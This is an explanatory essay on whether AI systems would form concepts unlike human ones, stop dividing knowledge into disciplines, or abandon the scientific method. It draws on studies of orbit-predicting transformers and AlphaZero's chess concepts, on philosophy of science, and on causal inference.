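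A network trained only on the spring predicted the motion well, but its theory spread nearly all its weight over 42 terms, although the true equation needs only one. As the researchers added more systems, the networks tended to converge, though they sometimes formed separate groups with different theories. Their theories resembled the Hamiltonian description at first and moved towards the Lagrangian one as the systems became more complicated. This supports the idea that more varied evidence leaves fewer workable theories. But Fu and colleagues had chosen the 172 terms so that both human descriptions were available, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network with more freedom would have found either.

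A more general design did much worse. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained it a little more on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. If the model had been predicting the orbits with Newton's law, it should have learned this task quickly.

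The model's predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best matched the predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

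The program always returns some formula, so a silly one mainly indicates that the model's predictions don't follow a simple law, not that the model has a theory of its own. The test was also harder than it looks, because heavy and light planets follow almost the same orbit, so the training data contained very little information about a planet's own mass. But that doesn't explain why distance is missing from the formulas.

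Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to study what models learn instead. They trained models on lists of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, yet the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The original training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and the models had kept enough information about the board to do that. This suggests that the convergence argument needs qualifying, because learners are pushed to find the regularities that their task rewards, and two learners in the same world may have different tasks.

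### Kepler, Newton and variables without names

A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced the orbit model's failure largely to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned which bins were adjacent, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal states. Without reliable distances, it couldn't have learned a law that depends on distance.

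Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back the model could look. With the first two changes and a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continued the curve, which is roughly what Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With a very short history, it represented forces. The reason is that for a small time step Δt, the next position depends only on the last two positions and the acceleration a:

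r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, so the model has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

This fits the argument that limited resources push learners towards particular concepts, since a model that could look further back worked without forces. It also shows how much those concepts can depend on an engineer's choices. Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find, an advantage nobody would have with a system learning about something people didn't understand. Both versions of the model still used human concepts, since physicists are as familiar with ellipses as with forces.

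In a 2022 experiment, a neural network seemed to find unfamiliar variables for describing a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University trained the network on video of moving objects and had it find the smallest set of variables that would predict the next frames. It estimated that the double pendulum needed 4.7 variables, close to the four that physicists use, which are the angles of the two arms and how fast each angle is changing. Two of the network's variables loosely matched the angles. The researchers compared the others with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but couldn't identify them. When they trained the network again, it found the same number of variables, but different ones.

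The unnamed variables may contain nothing that physicists don't already know, although people sometimes cite them as an example of alien physics. If A and B are the two angles, then A + B and A − B contain the same information and predict the motion just as well. A network can mix all four variables in far more complicated ways, and nothing in its training favours the mixture that physicists find convenient. Natural latents have a similar limitation, because they guarantee that two reasoners have the same information but not that they store it in a similar form.

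### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a better test of whether a machine can form human concepts without learning them from people. It started with random weights, knew only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched it for human chess concepts in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022).

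The researchers fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a concept from AlphaZero's internal states at one layer. They wrote definitions of 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that people built using their own knowledge of the game. As training went on, the probes became able to predict many of these concepts, often quite suddenly at around 32,000 steps. The researchers also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning. After about 128,000 steps, the values were close to those that beginners learn from books.

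A probe can show that information is present but not that the program uses it, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The piece values are better evidence of use, because the researchers estimated them from the program's own evaluations. Chess is also especially likely to lead to shared concepts, because AlphaZero and human players have the same pieces, rules and goal, and a player who ignores king safety soon loses. A system learning in a less constrained setting would have more freedom to form different concepts.

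Even in chess, the match between AI and human concepts is incomplete. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through AlphaZero's 20 main layers, and most of the patterns that an automatic search found in the later layers remain unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from AlphaZero's internal states. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may contain familiar ones in a form that simple probes can't detect.

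Separate training runs of AlphaZero also came to prefer different moves, even though they had the same design and differed only in their random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Of the four runs that McGrath and colleagues compared, two gave about 90% of their preference to one reply, and two gave almost as much to the other.

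### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Concepts that people don't have are harder to find, because nobody can write a probe for something they have never thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found a way to search for them:

1. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal states along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along worse ones, z⁻. They then looked for a simple direction v in the internal states that separated the two, by making the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible while keeping v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.
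2. They checked whether each candidate could be useful to another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They checked for novelty by testing whether they could reconstruct v better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

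The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and each grandmaster had a different set. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

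| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that slightly weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the earlier pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but combining the two in this kind of position was unfamiliar. In another puzzle based on the same concept, the grandmaster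 called an idea useful but "not natural". After studying the concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It had only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level already do that. Still, if the improvement is real, these concepts were new to the grandmasters but learnable. The study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected the ones that another network could learn from examples.

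The grandmasters also learned without any verbal explanation, because the method doesn't produce one. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like a combination of old ones, and that a truly novel concept may need a new word.

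## Whether AI systems would stop dividing knowledge into disciplines

An AI system that uses unfamiliar concepts would not necessarily abandon disciplines. It could replace half the concepts in a biology textbook and still treat biology as a different subject from astronomy, just as the grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts were still playing chess. Whether it would abandon disciplines also depends on why people divide knowledge into subjects.

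### What the published arguments claim

*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) comes closest to claiming that AI systems would stop dividing knowledge into disciplines. Carter, a computational biologist, argues that nothing in the nature of AI scientists would make them keep to the concepts people already use, much as nothing in a chess engine makes it explain its moves. The paper builds on Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which long settled periods end in revolutions that replace a field's basic concepts, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did. Such changes used to take generations, but AI systems might get through one in months, especially if they form research communities with their own conventions.

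Carter worries that people won't understand the results, which is a point about concepts, not disciplines. Kuhn's history also gives little reason to expect disciplines to disappear. Germ theory helped create bacteriology, and Kuhn observed in a 1990 address that a scientific revolution usually leaves more specialties than before. A community of AI agents with its own conventions and shared problems would closely resemble a new discipline.

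Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who founded a research collaboration called Polymathic AI, writes in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) that "nature does not obey disciplinary boundaries". Medical researchers, for example, study health through genes, proteins, cells, organs and symptoms, and none of these covers the whole patient. Ho wants to build a model that learns from sources as varied as telescopes, medical scanners and simulations, so that plasma experiments on Earth could improve its understanding of the cosmos. But Ho expects this model to help scientists work across disciplines, and doesn't propose getting rid of the disciplines. The essay also accepts a standard division within physics, in which each scale has its own "effective theory".

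*Genesis* (2024), by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, describes AI as a polymath. Mundie says in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025) that one of the book's central points is that these machines will command more subjects than any person or team could. Schmidt said at the book's launch that AI systems were already testing at 80–90% of graduate-level knowledge in every field, and that no person could match this, according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024). Mundie (2022) predicted in *Artificial General Intelligence* that such machines would reason across a whole subject in an integrated way, which people never will. But a polymath is someone who has mastered many disciplines, and Schmidt's comparison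 also assumes that there are separate fields to test.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who worked on an early robot scientist called Adam, argues that people divide knowledge into disciplines "because no person can master all of science", and that AI scientists don't have the same limits. The claim that AI systems would drop disciplines needs this premise. But King also expects thousands of specialized AI scientists to study the cell, some working on metabolism and others on ageing or stress, while higher-level agents combine their models.

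In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2025) makes the narrower claim that AI can solve a discipline's problems without using that discipline's expertise. Duede imagines physicists who design a working vaccine using only the tools of statistical mechanics. They would have bypassed the methods of immunology, but immunologists would still recognize and value the problem. None of these arguments goes as far as the claim that AI systems would stop dividing knowledge by subject.

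### Four meanings of "discipline"

Whether that claim is plausible depends on what a discipline is. Measles can illustrate four possible meanings:

- *A university department.* Departments of virology and paediatrics hire staff and teach students.
- *A heading in a list of topics.* A library shelves books on measles under medicine and books on vaccination law somewhere else.
- *A level of description.* Scientists can describe measles as a protein that attaches to a cell, as an illness in a patient, or as an outbreak in a city.
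- *A specialized part of a mind or team.* One person, program or region of a neural network deals with the chemistry of the virus, while another forecasts the number of cases.

The claim is true but trivial of departments, since an AI system doesn't need a salary or a degree. People would decide whether universities keep their departments, and they might want them for teaching and budgets long after AI systems had taken over the research.

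AI systems could plausibly stop using human lists of topics, because such lists are partly a matter of convention. The Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use, puts language in the 400s and literature in the 800s, with science, technology and the arts in between. A printed book can stand on only one shelf, but a system that searches by meaning can group the same document in many ways. AI systems that share results would still need some agreed labels, though these wouldn't have to match library headings. King expects software agents to become the main users of much scientific information, and to need stable identifiers and standard units.

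Levels of description and specialized parts are harder to judge, because people may have them for reasons that also apply to machines.

### How much specialization comes from human limits

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones gave an influential account of why researchers specialize. Every generation starts out knowing nothing, but has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new. For example, a student who can absorb 100 books before starting research can reach the frontier of five fields if each takes 20 books, but of only one if each takes 100.

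Researchers can respond by studying longer, specializing more narrowly, and working in teams to make up for what each member doesn't know. Jones found signs of all three in US patent records. Inventors' age at their first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade, they were switching fields less often, and the average team was growing by about 17% per decade.

A machine with a larger memory could avoid much of this burden. Its developers also need to train it only once, because they can copy the trained model, whereas every new chemist has to start from the beginning.

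Specialists can miss connections between fields that such a machine might find. King recounts how Don Swanson, an information scientist, found a possible treatment in 1986 by connecting separate sets of papers. Some linked fish oil to changes in the blood, including lower viscosity. Others linked high viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. No publication had directly connected fish oil with Raynaud's until Swanson did, and a small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients. An AI system that had read all the papers could look for thousands of such links.

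This is a good reason to expect AI systems to cross disciplinary boundaries more often than people do, but a weaker reason to expect them to have no boundaries, since human memory isn't the only limited resource. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system that concentrates on a narrow task can usually improve more than one that uses some of its capacity for unrelated tasks. Learning several tasks together can help if they share an underlying structure. If they don't, they may compete for the system's capacity and reduce its performance on each other, a problem called negative transfer. A larger model can cover more subjects before this happens, but its capacity is still limited.

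### Whether the world itself has levels

Some divisions between the sciences may come more from the structure of the world than from scientists' choices. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam considered how far such divisions could be overcome. They arranged the world in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Since things at each level consist of things from the level below, the laws of each level might follow from the laws of the one beneath it. Physics had already explained a good deal of chemistry, and chemistry a good deal of biology, so Oppenheim and Putnam thought it reasonable to assume, as a working hypothesis, that every level could be explained this way. If so, a machine that knew particle physics and had unlimited computing power might seem not to need biology or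 economics.

Jerry Fodor attacked this picture in *Special Sciences* (1974). One of Fodor's examples was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To reduce Gresham's law to physics, someone would have to translate "money" into physical terms.
2. Money can be banknotes, strings of shells or signed cheques, which have nothing in common that would interest a physicist.
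3. The translation would therefore be an open-ended list of unrelated physical arrangements, and no law of physics is about the things on such a list.
4. So the pattern that economists found is real, but a purely physical description would miss it.

Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but he denied that physics has the right categories for describing what payments have in common.

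Suppose, for example, that each person infected with a disease would pass it to R others if nobody were immune. In a simple model where everyone mixes evenly, the outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population is above 1 − 1/R. For measles, R is about 15, so that share is about 93%. The formula would work just as well for a bacterium with the same R. A system that simulated every molecule in a city would still learn something from the formula, because it also applies to other diseases.

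A reductionist can reply that Oppenheim and Putnam's hypothesis was about what lower-level laws can explain, and that each kind of money could have its own physical explanation. Jaegwon Kim added in 1992 that if the physical things behind a category had nothing in common, it would be hard to see why one law should hold for them all. Jade, for instance, turned out to be two different minerals, so a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. The natural answer for money is that shells and banknotes play the same role because people accept them expecting others to do the same, but that answer describes people and their expectations rather than particles.

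Even if higher-level descriptions could in principle be reduced to lower-level ones, they would still be useful, because calculating from the lower level takes more computing power. About 22 litres of air at normal pressure and 0°C contain 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules. Recording the position and velocity of each takes six numbers per molecule, or about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers, before any calculation begins. For many purposes an engineer needs only the pressure, volume and temperature. A much more powerful machine could calculate more from the lower level, but it would usually do better to use its computing power for cases where the simple description fails.

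### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, offered an explanation of why the world has levels. It begins with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart if Tempus puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the telephone rings, Hora loses only the work on the current subassembly.

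Suppose each part carries a 1% chance of an interruption. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90% of the time. If n is the number of parts in an assembly, the average number of parts a watchmaker has to handle to finish it, including wasted ones, is

(0.99<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / 0.01

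Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts for each watch he finishes. Hora finishes 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself) and handles about 10.6 parts per assembly, or about 1,170 in total. Tempus therefore takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon's rougher calculation gave about 4,000.

Without interruptions, Hora would be the slower of the two, because joining the subassemblies takes 110 extra steps. The formula implies that Hora's method is faster only if interruptions come more often than about once in 4,800 parts. By analogy, a reasoner that never made mistakes or ran short of memory might have little use for subassemblies. But real AI systems do make mistakes, and these do less damage to a long argument if its parts can be checked and repaired separately.

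Simon applied the same idea to nature. Complex things that form in stages from stable parts should be much more common than those that have to come together all at once. Things that form in stages also tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. For example, in a building where thin partitions split each room into cubicles, temperature differences might halve every ten minutes within a room but every ten hours between rooms. After an hour, the differences within a room would be below 2% of their original size, while those between rooms would still be at 93%. From then on, one temperature per room would be enough to predict how heat will move through the building.

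Any reasoner that has to economize would benefit from treating each nearly independent part of a system as a unit, much as Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents. Human disciplines may still divide the world in the wrong places. Simon also acknowledged that the world might contain important complex systems that can't be divided this way, and that people would find them hard to observe or understand. A machine with a much larger working memory might be able to handle such a system as a whole. This is the strongest argument that AI systems could do without levels, but it applies to particular systems and not to knowledge in general.

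### Subjects inside current models

Some language models have specialized parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks called experts, and a router saves computation by sending each token to only a few of them. The experts don't necessarily divide the work by subject. In 2024 Albert Jiang and colleagues at the French company Mistral examined Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, and found that the router used the experts in very similar proportions for technical papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles. The routing seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code.

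OLMoE, an open model that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released later that year, has 64 smaller experts per layer. Some of these handled much more code or scientific writing than they would have by chance. So experts can specialize by type of material, depending on the model's design and training.

Researchers have also looked for subjects among a model's features, the patterns they extract from its internal states. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li and colleagues found that features often active in the same documents tended to lie near each other inside Google's Gemma 2. Features for mathematics and code shared one region, which the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain. This is a division by subject, although most universities split mathematics and programming between departments. Such a grouping would be expected in a model trained on human text, where equations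 and code often appear together.

Another approach is to test whether training in one field helps a model in another. Ho describes pretraining a model on field A, training it further on field B, and comparing it with a model trained on B alone using the same amount of computing power. In small and some medium-sized tests, pretraining on simulations of biological fluids or oceans improved a model's performance in areas such as aerodynamics and astrophysics. This result counts against dividing knowledge by university department, since these subjects belong to different departments. But it fits the existing field of fluid dynamics, because the simulations all involve fluids.

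Transfer between subjects is less consistent in language models. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of reasoning. The models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained in other areas. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed training on the same kind of task. Ho acknowledges that researchers still have no rigorous way to measure how much knowledge one discipline shares with another inside a model.

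### How teams of AI agents divide their work

Developers who build teams of AI agents usually give the agents different jobs. King lists planning, literature search, coding, analysis, criticism and communication as common jobs, which are types of work rather than academic disciplines.

The Virtual Lab, which James Zou's group at Stanford University and its collaborators described in 2025, was organized more like a human laboratory. An AI agent acting as principal investigator created a team of three other agents, an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, to design small proteins that bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. All the agents ran on the same language model with different instructions, so the immunologist had no training that the others lacked. The roles may have helped each agent focus on part of the problem, or the model may have been copying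 how people staff a laboratory.

Agents could have reasons to divide their work even if they all knew everything. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that AI agents benefit from working in groups at least as much as human researchers do, and with fewer drawbacks. A group that pursues several approaches is less likely to abandon the right one too early, as medical researchers nearly did with the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But a group can pursue several approaches without dividing the work into disciplines such as physics and biology. For example, it could assign teams of agents to rival explanations of the same outbreak and have each team look for evidence against the other explanations.

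Laboratory work gives a stronger reason to divide labour by subject. King points out that a million agents can produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them, because experiments need instruments, samples and time. Growing a virus and observing a galaxy require different equipment in different places, no matter how much the system in charge knows about both.

### What would count as evidence

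Each meaning of "discipline" needs a different test:

| Meaning | Evidence that the division is disappearing | Evidence that it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Universities merge departments because AI systems have made the separation pointless | Universities found new departments around AI-led research |
| List of topics | AI systems that manage their own archives use no stable headings and lose nothing by it | They settle on stable headings without instructions to do so |
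| Level of description | A system forecasts outbreaks cheaply from low-level data, with no internal variable for quantities such as the number of people infected | Such variables form without human labels, and forecasts get worse when researchers remove them |
| Specialized part | Disabling any part of a model harms every subject about equally, and agents that organize themselves don't specialize | Disabling one part harms some subjects much more than others, and agents specialize unprompted |

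As with the question of shared concepts, a system trained on unlabelled measurements would provide better evidence than one trained on human writing, although people would still have chosen the measuring instruments.

Ho proposes mapping which scientific datasets help a model learn from which others, and comparing the map with the connections researchers already make in their publications. The map could show clusters that match the familiar sciences, clusters that nobody recognizes, or no clusters. Unfamiliar clusters would suggest that the model had divided knowledge differently, and only a map with no clusters would support the claim that it had stopped dividing knowledge.

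## Whether AI systems would abandon the scientific method

"The scientific method" is at least as vague as "discipline". School textbooks describe a single procedure, in which scientists form a hypothesis, test it by experiment and revise it if it fails. *Big data* (2019) describes a loop between experimental data and mathematical theory that dates from Galileo. Philosophers dispute whether any one procedure covers all of science. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that scientists should propose bold hypotheses and try hard to refute them. Paul Feyerabend replied in *Against Method* (1975) that great scientists had broken every rule philosophers proposed. Galileo, for instance, defended a moving Earth before anyone could answer the best objections to it.

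If Feyerabend is right, there is no single method for AI systems to abandon. The claim becomes testable only when it names a particular practice, such as one of these:

- *Testing hypotheses.* Scientists check their guesses against evidence that could prove them wrong.
- *Experimenting.* They change something to see what happens, instead of only observing.
- *Seeking explanations.* They try to find out why something happens, not just what will happen next.
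- *Social checks.* They publish their work, review one another's papers and repeat one another's experiments.

People already do some science without experiments or a known mechanism. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, and Newton published a law of gravity without explaining how gravity works.

### Whether enough data could replace hypotheses

The best-known argument that the scientific method would become obsolete is about data rather than AI. In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued that scientists with enough data could stop proposing models and let algorithms find patterns. He pointed to Google, which ranked web pages by their links without knowing why one page was better than another. His main scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of new species without knowing what they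 looked like or how they lived.

Part of this argument is right, since statistics can replace hand-built theory for some tasks. Language models now translate between languages without any grammar rules from linguists. But engineers judge such a model by its predictions on text that was not in its training data, which is a way of testing a guess. Google also tests changes to its search engine in randomized experiments on its users. Venter's discovery relied on theory too, because a string of DNA is evidence of a new species only to someone who knows that organisms inherit DNA and roughly how much it varies within a species.

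Theory also affects which data people collect. The Large Hadron Collider produces up to 600 million particle collisions a second, and physicists keep only a tiny fraction, which they select partly by what their theories predict. They found the Higgs boson in 2012 because they knew what traces it should leave. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a different objection in *The End of Theory in Science?* (2009), arguing that science must explain patterns as well as find them.

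In Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?*, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten identified the most serious mistake in Anderson's argument. Anderson had written that scientists distrust correlations because they might be coincidences. Felten replied that enough data can rule out coincidence but can't show what causes what. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, spinach may build muscle. But people in poor health may also dislike spinach, or some illness may cause both the weakness and the dislike.

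More data only partly guards against chance correlations. A chance correlation between two variables is less likely to survive as more records of them are collected, but adding variables creates more pairs that could correlate by chance. A set of 1,000 unrelated variables contains 499,500 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test for correlation, about 500 will pass.

Few people have defended Anderson's position as openly. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) observes that people rarely argue explicitly for the ideal of science without theory, which mostly appears in how researchers describe their methods. But Voit (2019), in *Perspective*, says that data mining has replaced much of biology's hypothesis-driven reasoning with generalization from data.

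### Why observation alone can't identify causes

Felten's point can be made exact. Let X be 1 for people who eat spinach and Y be 1 for people with strong muscles. Suppose that each is 1 for half the population and that they agree 90% of the time. Then 45% of people have both, 45% have neither, 5% only eat spinach and 5% are only strong. At least three explanations produce exactly these percentages:

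- *X causes Y.* Half of people happen to eat spinach, and their strength then matches their diet 90% of the time.
- *Y causes X.* Half of people happen to be strong, and their diet then matches their strength 90% of the time.
- *A hidden cause.* Half of people are in good health, and diet and strength each match health about 94.7% of the time.

An experimenter can separate them by setting one variable and watching the other:

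| Explanation | Y is 1 among people observed with X = 1 | Y is 1 after setting X to 1 | X is 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Hidden cause | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Bayes' rule gives the value of each piece of evidence for choosing between explanations A and B:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

All three explanations give every observation the same probability, so the ratio is always 1, and a billion more records would not change the odds. An experiment changes them quickly. If the experimenter gives spinach to ten randomly chosen people and nine become strong, the ratio is 1.8<sup>9</sup> × 0.2, or about 40 to 1 in favour of "X causes Y" over either alternative.

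A very intelligent system might think of hidden causes that people had missed, or design a cheaper experiment. But however intelligent it is, it cannot choose between explanations that predict the same observations unless it intervenes or adds an assumption. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa and colleagues proved a general version of this limit in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). For almost every causal model, observations alone do not determine all the effects of interventions.

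### When assumptions are enough

Assumptions can sometimes take the place of an experiment. If X always comes before Y, then Y can't cause X, but concluding that X causes Y still requires assuming that no hidden cause affects both. A third variable can also help. If rain and a garden sprinkler are both related to wet grass but not to each other, then the wet grass isn't causing either of them. This assumes that rain and the sprinkler really are unrelated, and that two opposite effects aren't cancelling out.

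With numerical measurements, the shape of the random variation can reveal the causal direction. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that only one direction fits the data if the relationships are straight lines, the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden causes. Their method doesn't help with the spinach data, which consist of yes-or-no answers.

Chance events can also serve as experiments, as they did in the study of cholera in Victorian London. William Farr, a government statistician, found that deaths fell steadily with height above the Thames. Low districts were closer to the contaminated river, but Farr thought that bad air was collecting on low ground. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak. It could not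 have derived the idea of a waterborne germ, because nobody had recorded anything about one.

The physician John Snow collected the missing information. In part of south London, two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, one from a filthy stretch of the Thames and the other from a cleaner stretch upstream. Early in the 1854 outbreak, the first company's customers had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses and the second's had 37. Snow didn't assign anyone's water supply, but he could reasonably assume that neighbours with different suppliers were otherwise alike.

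AI systems trained on human writing can answer many causal questions without running experiments because people have already run them. For example, a model's answer that vitamin C cures scurvy relies on trials that began in the 18th century. This advantage does not extend to questions nobody has tested.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known case that a superior mind could learn a great deal from very little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a message from another universe. A civilization full of Einsteins spends a decade on each frame of the message and works out the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the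 third frame.

Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". People sometimes retell this as the stronger claim that the system would deduce the theory.

Webcam frames of a falling apple couldn't make general relativity the dominant hypothesis. For an apple near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's prediction by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while a pixel in a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Yudkowsky points out that each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. In principle, 20 bits could pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and an image contains millions of bits. But bits only help to choose between hypotheses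 that predict them differently, and the apple's fall provides none that distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory.

A computational physicist who replied in 2023 doubted that the frames would even favour Newton's law of gravity. The apple would fall the same way if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled equally on everything. A second apple wouldn't help much, because two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798 by hanging small lead balls near very large ones and shielding them from draughts.

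Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a system that had explored all of mathematics might find general relativity as simple as Newton's theory, and so rank it highly from the start. That could be true, but it would only affect which theories the system favored at first. The system would still need something like Cavendish's apparatus or a telescope to find out which theory was right.

The story's characters use much of the scientific method. They can't experiment at first, but they test their hypotheses more carefully than most scientists do. They propose rival models, fit them to the first 32 rows of an image, and check them against the remaining 224. A second image later contradicts one of the two leading theories.

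More intelligence also can't replace repeated measurement of chaotic systems, because small errors in predicting them grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of weather forecasts, which are worse than historical averages after about ten days. If a system's errors double every day, measuring its starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful prediction.

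### Prediction without explanation

An AI system could test its predictions carefully without trying to explain them. In The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher argue that AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They say that people trusted Enlightenment science because others could test and repeat each step, and that because AI systems give answers without such steps, people will need entirely different ways to justify those answers.

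The worry about understanding is reasonable, but the essay overstates the contrast with earlier science. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for decades before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Biologists tested Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, against shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Mathematicians accept computer-checked proofs that nobody can explain. In each case people tested the result rather than the steps that led to it. The essay is also about what people will understand, and leaves open whether an AI system would look for explanations of its own.

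Explanations are most useful for cases that nobody has recorded. Djajadikerta's example is James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations implied that waves could travel through empty space, and these waves later made radio possible. A system trained to predict the existing measurements might have matched Maxwell's accuracy without suggesting radio. The transformer that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law is a real example of accurate prediction without explanation.

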